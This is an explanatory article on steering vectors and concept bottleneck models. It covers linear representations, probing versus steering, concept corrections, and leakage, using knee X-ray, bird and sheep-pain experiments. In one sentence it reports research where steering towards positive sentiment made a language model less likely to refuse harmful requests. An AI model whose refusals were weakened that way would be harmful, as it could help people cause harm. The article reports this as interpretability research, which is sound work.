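# Steering vectors and concept-based models: what they reveal, what they cost in accuracy, and whether the cost is worth paying

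## Directions, concepts and the ways accuracy can be lost

Steering vectors and concept-based models are two ways to make neural networks easier to understand and control. A neural network turns an input, such as an X-ray or a sentence, into an answer through millions or billions of arithmetic operations. Training sets the numbers in those operations, and the finished network often works well even when no one can say why it gave a particular answer.

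A steering vector is a list of numbers that engineers add to a network's internal state while it runs, to push its behaviour towards some property such as a formal tone. A concept-based model is a network designed to make its predictions through properties that people can name, such as "bone spur" in a knee X-ray. Researchers present both as interpretable methods, but they have a reputation for reducing accuracy. Published losses range from almost nothing to twenty percentage points, partly because researchers measure different things and call them all "accuracy". Telling these measurements apart takes some knowledge of how a network computes.

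### Activations and the residual stream

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result on. The list at one layer for one input is called an activation. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a separate activation for every token at every layer.

In the transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the list it receives. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some updates come from attention blocks, which bring in information from other tokens, and others come from feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's list on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token. Steering is simple because updates are added: a vector that an engineer adds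 at layer 14 enters the sum just as a layer's own output does, and every later layer computes with it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

An activation in a mid-sized language model holds several thousand numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions, so the further an activation lies along the "formal tone" direction, the more formal the text.

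The idea goes back to word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to whole words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is often "queen", as if the same direction led from male to female throughout the vocabulary. The pattern was less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, scored 75 percent on analogy tests but below 30 percent on a larger benchmark.

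Transformers provided better evidence, much of it from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers probed a small model trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes for black against white discs were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99 percent, so the model had encoded the board in terms the researchers had not tried first. Deleting a direction is a harder test than reading it. In an experiment from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), removing the sentiment directions from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, cut its accuracy at classifying reviews by 38 points, to 62 percent.

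The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers every concept a network uses, is false. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. A circle needs two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it, although it still lies in a plane within the model's activation space.

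Even the circle of weekday activations can be a poor guide for steering. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B around this circle in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Times of day, uncertainty between two days and ordinary web text did not produce activations that filled the gaps. The days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle, and a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday seems to mean nothing.

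A direction can also change its meaning while the model runs, which is a more practical worry. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed a role-play in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it flipped on questions about the role-play's subject, so that false answers scored higher for factuality than true ones. They also found that steering along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

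None of this refutes the weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions. But that version is too hard to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, anyone can excuse a failure by replying that the concept was not among the "some". They propose that every such claim name the model, the place in the network, the concept and the data, and state whether the concept is merely readable there or whether the network uses it.

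### Reading a direction and writing to it

A toy network with two numbers per activation shows the difference between reading a direction and writing to it. Suppose the activation for one sentence is (3, 1) and the direction for formal tone is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. We read the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is the projection of the activation onto the direction, and it serves as a formality score. We write to the direction by adding a multiple of it to the activation. With a steering strength of 2, the new activation is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6), and its formality score is 4.6, exactly 2 higher.

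Suppose the next layer computes the network's answer as 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second. Before steering, the answer is 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. After steering, it is 3.36 − 1.56 = 1.8. Steering raised the formality score but did not change the answer, because the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the formality arrow. We could therefore measure formality in this network with perfect accuracy and learn nothing about how it reaches its answers.

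Steering can also do unintended harm. With the same numbers, if politeness lies along (1, 0), steering for formality also raises the politeness score from 3 to 4.2. Large networks cannot avoid such overlaps entirely because they represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that a direction estimated from a limited set of texts can also pick up whatever else tends to accompany the concept in those texts.

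The best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for writing it. Suppose that texts with the concept differ from texts without it by 2, on average, in both numbers. For unrelated reasons, the first number also varies a lot from text to text (variance 16), while the second varies little (variance 1). If these variations are independent, the weights that best separate the two groups are each difference divided by its variance, which gives 2/16 = 0.125 and 2/1 = 2. A good probe therefore nearly ignores the first number, although the concept shifts both equally. Steering along the probe would mainly move the second number and leave out nearly half of the change.

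Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions running from a probe of this kind to the plain difference between the two groups' averages. The best probe scored the right example higher in 96 to 98 percent of pairs, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the difference of averages, while for sentiment the two steered about equally well.

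Other experiments test directly whether the network uses what a probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 percent of statements. Deleting 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting 16 random features flipped 1 percent. Some of that difference is expected, because the first group was chosen partly for its influence on the answer. Still, the probe's weights gave little indication of which features affected the answer.

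In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) report a cleaner case in much smaller models, two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets. They could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet deleting that information did not reduce accuracy on their harder test sets. They also found signs that related directions help to guide attention, so calling the depth information "unused" may be too strong even here.

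### Concept activation vectors

The method that linked reading concepts from a network's activations to writing them in came from image classification. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to explain a classifier through concepts the user chose, whereas earlier methods highlighted pixels. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the trained network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough.

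To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they add a tiny multiple ε of the vector v to the activation f(x) of a zebra photo x, and see how the network's zebra score h responds:

S(x) = [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

The share of zebra photos for which S is positive measures the concept's influence on the class. Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from one half. On two widely used image networks, the method confirmed that stripes matter for zebras. It also showed that the concept "female" mattered for aprons, an association nobody had set out to teach the network.

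A steering vector makes the same addition at full size and keeps it in place while the model generates text, though researchers usually compute it from contrasting pairs of texts. The formula describes how the network responds to small changes around an activation, and a full-size addition can be too large for it to apply. Concept bottleneck models also use concepts that people choose, but they predict the concepts first and then the answer from those concepts alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these models, mentions image classifiers from 2009 that already used human-defined attributes as an intermediate step.

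### Explaining a finished model or building concepts in

Concept activation vectors do not change the network, so they cannot affect its task accuracy. However, the explanation they give may describe something the network does not rely on. An explanation that matches the network's computation is called faithful. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses causal necessity to distinguish built-in methods from after-the-fact explanations. A method counts as built in if its interpretable parts lie on the path from input to answer, so that changing them changes the answer.

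A strict concept bottleneck computes the answer only from the concept scores, which puts accuracy at risk. Knab and colleagues state that, to lose no accuracy, the scores must contain all the information the input holds about the answer. Real concept lists seldom meet this condition. If two bird species differ only in tail shape and the list has no entry for tails, the listed concepts cannot distinguish them. During training, the model may learn to encode the missing information in small variations of the other scores. Researchers call this leakage, and it protects accuracy but makes the explanation worse. Designers can also add a side channel, a route to the answer that bypasses the named concepts, but the concepts then explain only part of the result.

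### What "accuracy" covers, and how to compare it

A concept bottleneck model has lost task accuracy if it scores below a black-box model, meaning a comparable network with no interpretability constraint. This loss applies whenever the model is used, even if no one looks at the concepts.

Steering can harm performance in a different way. It leaves the model unchanged when the vector is off, but while the vector is on, abilities that nobody meant to change may suffer, and this side effect tends to grow with steering strength. When Sadeghi and Becker steered a Llama model towards admitting ignorance on factual questions, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points among its uncertain errors, but also by 7 points among questions it had been answering correctly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites work in which steering towards positive sentiment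 made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and other work in which high steering strengths degraded the generated text.

Accuracy figures don't include the cost of labels and computation. Early concept bottleneck models needed training data annotated for every concept, which few datasets have. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that has to be trained. The same money could have been spent on more data or a larger model, which might have improved accuracy.

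An accuracy gap between a concept model and a black-box model can be attributed to interpretability only if both have the same training data, model size and training budget. Otherwise the measured gap may be too large or too small. A concept model that starts from a weak image network loses accuracy for reasons unrelated to concepts, while one that learns from extra concept labels may gain accuracy that a black-box model could have gained from the same labels. For language models, matching size is not enough, because two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

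A steered model can be compared with the same model unsteered, but researchers still have to choose the steering strength, and one direction may look more effective than another only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that shifted the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They acknowledge that directions matched this way may still disturb the model by different amounts on the task.

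To check whether a steering vector lowers accuracy on tasks it was not meant to change, researchers usually run MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) with the vector on and off. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released this test in 2020. It has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25 percent on average. Researchers also use MMLU to compare whole models.

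Small changes in MMLU scores need careful interpretation. Guessing scores about 25 percent, so a fall from 65 to 60 percent removes an eighth of the model's margin over guessing. A score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 0.4 points on the full test, but about 2 points on a sample of ten questions per subject, where a one-point loss may be due to chance. MMLU also only requires the model to choose a letter, so a model can keep its score while its longer answers become repetitive or incoherent.

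## The first concept bottleneck models: knee X-rays and birds

The attribute-based image classifiers of 2009 soon fell behind ordinary neural networks, and predicting concepts before the final label gained a reputation for lowering accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues challenged that reputation in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They gave the method its present name, described a simple way to turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, and compared the result with the same network trained without concepts.

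### From image to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, takes an image x and computes k concept scores, one for each concept on a list that people drew up beforehand. The second, f, computes the answer y from those scores alone:

y = f(g(x))

To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to hold k numbers, one for each concept, and add a training penalty when a number differs from its concept's label. After training, the model needs only the image, not the labels.

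Suppose a model for knee X-rays has three concepts, each scored from 0 to 3: bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space, and sclerosis, which is abnormally dense bone. Let f be linear:

grade = 0.5 × spurs + 0.4 × narrowing + 0.1 × sclerosis

For one X-ray, g gives scores of 2, 1 and 1, so the grade is 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. A radiologist checks the image and decides the supposed spur is an artefact. She changes the spur score to 0, a concept correction that lowers the grade to 0.5. The edit also shows whether the model would still predict the same grade if it had found no spur, which she could not test in an ordinary network.

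### Three ways to train the two parts

Training uses a concept loss, which measures how far the concept scores are from the concept labels, and a task loss, which measures how far the final answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, while f learns to predict the answer from the concept labels that people supplied. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives g's imperfect scores for the first time. Sequential training starts with the same g but then trains f on the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise, over all training images,

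task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The weight λ sets how much predicting the concepts correctly counts in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a black-box model with a layer that has one unit per concept. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows very large.

In the knee example, the choice of training method determines whether a radiologist's correction improves the grade. Suppose the true scores are 2 for spurs and 1 for each of the other two concepts, the correct grade is 1.5, and g always reports half the true spur score. An independently trained f keeps its weight of 0.5 for spurs, so the model gives 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0. If a radiologist corrects the spur score from 1 to 2, the grade rises to the correct 1.5. A sequentially trained f doubles the spur weight to 1.0 to compensate for g's error, so the model gives 1.5 without any correction.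 But if the radiologist then enters the true spur score, the grade rises to 2.5, which is wrong.

Joint training can make this mismatch larger if λ is small. With squared errors, a grade that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, and a spur score that is off by 1 adds λ. The spur error makes up 80 percent of the loss at λ = 1 but only about 4 percent at λ = 0.01, where correcting it would lower the loss very little.

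### No cost on knees, some cost on birds

The X-ray experiment used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at risk of it. Each data point is one knee of one patient at one visit. The model predicted the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, from ten concepts that describe spurs, narrowing and sclerosis in different parts of the knee.

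The bird experiment used the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The 112 concepts were yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. One crowdworker, not a bird expert, had labelled each photograph, and the labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings.

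| Model | X-ray error (in grades) | Bird error (percent of photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Black-box model that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, for predicting a grade from 0 to 3. The joint and sequential bottlenecks had errors 0.023 of a grade lower than the black-box model's, a difference larger than the variation between training runs. On birds, the joint model was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the black box, and the other two bottlenecks were more than 6 points less accurate.

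The model in the second row of the table learns from the same concept labels, but its answer does not have to pass through the concepts. On X-rays it comes within 0.007 of the joint bottleneck, a difference that chance could explain, so most of the bottleneck's advantage probably came from the extra labels. On birds, the bottleneck's accuracy loss grows from 2.4 to 3.7 points when measured against this model.

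The X-ray model probably lost no accuracy from its bottleneck because radiologists define the grade using nearly the same concepts. *Risk factors associated with knee osteoarthritis severity* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines grade 2 as definite bone spurs and possible narrowing, and grade 4 as large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and definite bony deformity. The model's ten concepts cover all of these findings except deformity.

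The preparation of the data also helped, because it removed a distinction that a model could not reliably make from the concepts. Except for joint space narrowing, the Osteoarthritis Initiative had recorded the concepts only for patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues set the missing values to zero for everyone else, which left most knees of grades 0 and 1 indistinguishable by their concepts, and they merged those two grades.

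They also analysed a simplified case to show how a bottleneck can be more accurate than a direct model. The input has d numbers, the k concepts are linear functions of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². Both models approach the best possible predictor as the training data grow. Near that limit, the independent bottleneck's remaining excess error, divided by the direct model's, is at most

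[(k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_C² = 1 and σ_Y² = 4, this comes to 1.04/5, or about 0.21. The bottleneck has about a fifth of the excess error because it learns the noisy last step from 10 numbers instead of 1,000. This is consistent with the X-ray results, where a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the black-box model trained on all of it. But the derivation assumes that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the answer, and the predicted advantage is small when the concept labels are noisy.

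The bird task meets neither condition. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that classifiers given the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph identify only about 37 percent of the birds. A network that can use every visual detail therefore has a large advantage. Small concept errors also do more damage than in the knee task, because a wrong beak shape can point to a different species, whereas a slightly wrong spur score shifts an arthritis grade only slightly. The bottlenecks got about 3 percent of the bird concepts wrong, or three or four per photograph. Joint training recovers much of the lost accuracy because it lets the concept scores adapt to the task, possibly through leakage.

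A concept bottleneck can still lose accuracy when the concepts define the grade. In *Knee-xRAI*, Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) graded 8,260 knee X-rays, also derived from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, on the full five-grade scale. They used weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large misses more. A classifier given only measurements of narrowing, spurs and sclerosis reached 0.629, while a model that also used features taken directly from the image reached 0.844. They attribute the gap to the limited set of measurements rather than to interpretability itself. Their explanation is plausible, since specialists had annotated the findings on only 400 to 500 images, and at one of four sites the system's spur grades barely agreed with the specialists' (kappa 0.10). Still, a hospital that can afford only a few hundred annotations would face the same gap.

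All these comparisons use test images that resemble the training images, but Koh and colleagues also built a bird test with changed backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and, for training, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths. For the test, they reshuffled which backgrounds went with which species. The black-box model's error rose to 62.7 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each concept, so the training images showed "black wing" against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting the concept. The test is artificial, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to help in this way.

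### What corrections add

The main attraction of the design is that a person can correct the concepts the model predicts. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels. On X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on a separate set of images. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, far more than any difference between the models in the table.

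The training schemes behaved as the worked example suggests. On X-rays, the independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were corrected. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when its concept scores were replaced with the true ones. On birds, the same λ kept concept error near 3 percent, so the effect of a given λ depends on the task.

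Corrections did not always work well, even when the concepts were accurate. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network f in the X-ray model with a linear one, task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. A team that wants a correctable model therefore has to test how much corrections improve its predictions, as well as measure its accuracy.

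Correcting concepts was less direct for the birds. The joint and sequential models pass f unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so there is no obvious number to enter for "yes" or "no". The researchers entered the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no", and corrected related concepts, such as all the wing colours, together. Accuracy improved substantially only after they had corrected several groups. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the joint model that passed scores.

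Correcting the bird concepts in random order was part of the difficulty. Shin, Jo and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) that halving the bird error took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. Correcting every concept brought the error to zero, but majority voting gives all photographs of a species the same labels, so entering the full set nearly amounts to entering the species.

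On a set of skin images, where the concepts do not determine the diagnosis in this way, about 29 percent error remained after Shin and colleagues corrected every concept. Corrections increased the error of sequential and joint models on that set. Shin and colleagues also traced a failure on birds to the common practice of entering zero for any concept that is not visible. On photographs where the model had every concept right, this rule multiplied the error more than sevenfold, because it recorded a hidden black wing as not black.

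The benefits are similarly uneven in newer models. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), raising the scores of the concepts labelled as present increased bird accuracy from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. This fixed 61 percent of the wrong answers but made 10 percent of the right ones wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports how corrections affected AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, in three cancer-imaging tasks. AUC rose by 0.139 for lung nodules, but by only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses.

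All these experiments take their corrections from a dataset, whereas a real radiologist makes mistakes, has limited time and may be swayed by the model's scores. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist with a bottleneck model might outperform either alone, but said that showing this would require studies with people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examines the question.

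### The price in sheep

According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), bottlenecks still often lower accuracy relative to opaque models. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) measured the effect on accuracy in a task much like knee grading. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, they tried to automate a veterinary scale for judging a sheep's pain from its ears, eyes and nose. They had 484 labeled photographs, of which 334 showed no pain, 126 moderate pain and 24 severe pain.

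A model that always answers "no pain" is right for 69 percent of these photographs. They therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The constant answer scores 0 on this measure, and perfect agreement scores 1.

Their first model compared each part of the face with written descriptions from the pain scale and listed the closest matches as the explanation for its output. Deleting a description changed the output by about 0.0001, when outputs ran from about 1 to 10, even though the explanations looked convincing. They then built a bottleneck model that scores eight states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and computes the pain level from those scores with a linear f. They trained it jointly, with λ = 1.

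The bottleneck reached a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the first model and 0.609 for a black-box model that gave no explanations. Each figure is an average over five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data, with standard deviations of 0.077, 0.084 and 0.046. The gaps are about as large as the variation between rounds, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single difference is significant. The bottleneck's accuracy was 80.4 percent, compared with 83.1 percent for the black-box model.

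Two further experiments help to show where the bottleneck loses accuracy. Training it without concept labels left kappa at 0.528, but concept accuracy fell from 80 to 11 percent. Training the eight scores to match their concepts therefore lowered kappa very little, and nobody could have told from the pain results that the scores had lost their meanings. The other experiment removed a step in which the model shares information between parts of the face before scoring them. Each score then had to depend on its own region alone, such as the eye, and described that region more faithfully, so concept accuracy rose to 91 percent. But kappa fell to 0.446, which is 0.163 below the black-box model and nearly double the earlier gap.

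The concept accuracy of 80 percent was also a serious problem. Most sheep in the data have relaxed faces, so a baseline that always names the most common state for each region would have scored 87 percent. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán argue that their model gave up some accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. It did find 53 percent of rotated ears, which make up only 9 percent of all ears, and 59 percent of partly closed eyes. But their counts for each state imply that the model was right about 91 percent of ears and 92 percent of eyes, better than the baseline for both. The whole shortfall came from noses, where the model was right only 26 percent of the time and the baseline would have scored 89 percent.

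The most severe nose state, a muzzle tensed into a long V, occurs once in the dataset. In 12 closely examined test photographs, the model assigned it to 6 of 11 noses, all of them relaxed, and each time counted it as evidence against pain. One explanation for a healthy sheep listed a "strongly tense sheep muzzle" as a reason to conclude that the animal felt no pain.

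## Where the accuracy on the bird benchmark comes from

In the sheep experiment, the scores inside a bottleneck could lose their meanings without lowering the model's accuracy, and something similar may be happening with birds. Published concept models often identify the right species for 70 percent or more of the photographs, yet classifiers given only the crowdworkers' concept labels for each photograph are right for about 37 percent. Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a score can capture finer detail than a yes-or-no label. The rest would be leakage, meaning information about the species hidden in the concept scores.

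### How a score for fur can tell cats from dogs

Leakage happens easily when a model uses soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, fur and tail. Cats and dogs have both, so correct labels cannot separate them. But the part of the model that scores the concepts takes the whole photograph as input, so it can score fur slightly above tail for cats and do the reverse for dogs. The second part of the model then only has to compare the two scores to tell the animals apart.

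Joint training encourages this code. Suppose a model that doesn't use the code gives both concepts a score of 0.95 for every animal. Its concept loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the two scores, is 0.1026. If it instead gives a cat 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail, and a dog the reverse, the concept loss rises only to 0.1027, but the task loss can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, almost to zero. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to exceed about 6,000 before the code no longer lowered the total loss. Measuring concept accuracy would not reveal the code, because all the scores still round to "yes".

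The code also interferes with corrections. Suppose the model gives a dog 0.94 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and a person confirms that it has fur by setting that score to 1. Fur now scores higher than tail, so the model changes its correct answer, dog, to cat.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage through mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much uncertainty about B disappears once one knows A. If C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the answer, the score leaks information about the answer when

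I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

If there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true label for fur carries 0 bits of information about the species, while the score in the example carries 1 bit, which is enough to tell the two apart. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

Training the two parts separately does not solve the problem. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. Both concepts were false for every image, so the training labels did not distinguish one digit from another. Yet a second network given only these two scores could tell odd digits from even ones with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes"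 and "no", so the score for "is a four" also reflects which kinds of non-four the image resembles.

Missing concepts make the leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had labels for only two of them. A network given the true labels of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores must have contained information about the third. They then added a spare, unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept. The unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the two named scores still leaked.

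An obvious remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1, which produces hard concepts. These models are usually less accurate, and Havasi and colleagues tried to win back the loss in two ways. They let the model score concepts one after another, so that it can learn that fur rules out scales, and they added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. Users can turn the side channel off when they need an answer that rests on named concepts alone. Comparing the model with and without it also gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

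completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

Here C is the whole list of concepts and X is the image. A value of 1 means the image adds no information about the answer beyond the concepts.

### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, took a different route and gave each concept more room. From the image, their model computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes on a mixture of the two:

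c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

Suppose that, for one photograph, the vectors for "black wing" are c⁺ = (2, 1) and c⁻ = (0, 3), and the model sets p to 0.1. The mixture is then (0.2, 2.8). If a birdwatcher sees that the wing is black, she sets p to 1 and the mixture becomes (2, 1). To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces p with the true label at random, typically a quarter of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported that the model was at least as accurate as ordinary networks, and that corrections helped it more than they helped standard bottlenecks. They presented the design as a way to overcome the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

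The same design also creates a side channel, through which information about the image can bypass the scores. Both vectors come from the image, so they differ from photograph to photograph. Another black-winged bird might have c⁺ = (2, 5), and the model can use that difference to tell the species apart, although the user sees the same "black wing" score for both. With the usual 16 numbers per vector, the model gets 1,792 numbers from the 112 bird concepts, while the user sees only 112 scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues expected the vectors to preserve more information about the image than single scores can. That would help to explain the model's accuracy, but it also means the scores leave out part of what determines the answer.

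### An audit of the bird benchmark

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy on the bird benchmark passes through the concept scores, and where the information in those scores comes from. They first compared Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which most researchers train on, with the crowdworkers' labels for individual photographs. The two sets agree on only about 82 percent of photograph–concept pairs, rising to 84 percent when the comparison is restricted to labels the crowdworkers were sure of.

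Some of the disagreement arises because a bird's pose hides its legs or tail, some because the majority vote erases differences between males and females, and some because crowdworkers made mistakes. A model that judged each concept from what is visible would match the majority-vote labels about 82 percent of the time, but published models match them about 95 percent of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a model can only do that by recognising the species, or something close to it, and predicting the concepts typical of that species. High concept accuracy on this benchmark is therefore partly a sign that a model is inferring concepts from the species instead of detecting them in the image.

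The 37 percent figure comes from the same audit and is the best result among three kinds of classifier. Saralajew and colleagues treat it as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a network can detect shades of colour and shape that a yes-or-no label leaves out. A concept model that predicts only from its named concepts might therefore score well above 37 percent, though nobody knows by how much.

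They then tested whether a model's answers depend on anything besides its visible concept scores. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to name the species from those scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's. A concept embedding model named the species correctly 76.9 percent of the time, but the classifier reached only 69.7 percent. Given the hidden vectors instead, the classifier reached 75.0 percent, so the vectors held most of the information missing from the scores. With models trained on the labels for individual photographs, the gap between the model's accuracy and that of the classifier using only scores grew from 7 to 15 points.

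An ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck had a much smaller gap. Trained on the individual labels, it was 58.2 percent accurate, and its scores alone were enough for 57.2 percent. That is still 20 points more than the crowdworkers' labels allow, so most of this model's extra information must be in the scores.

To find out where the accuracy comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They replaced the usual image network with one that processes small square patches and takes each concept's score from the patch that matches it best. They trained these models only on the majority-vote concept labels, without species labels, and again measured how well a simple classifier could predict the species from the scores.

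| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy (percent) | Species accuracy from the scores (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

The photographs are 224 pixels on each side, so a 33-pixel patch can show a beak but not a whole bird. Using such patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points, to near the 37 percent reference. Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Concept accuracy also fell, partly because some patterns and shapes are too large for a patch, and the patch network may differ from the usual one in other ways. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge these possible differences and present the comparison as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown.

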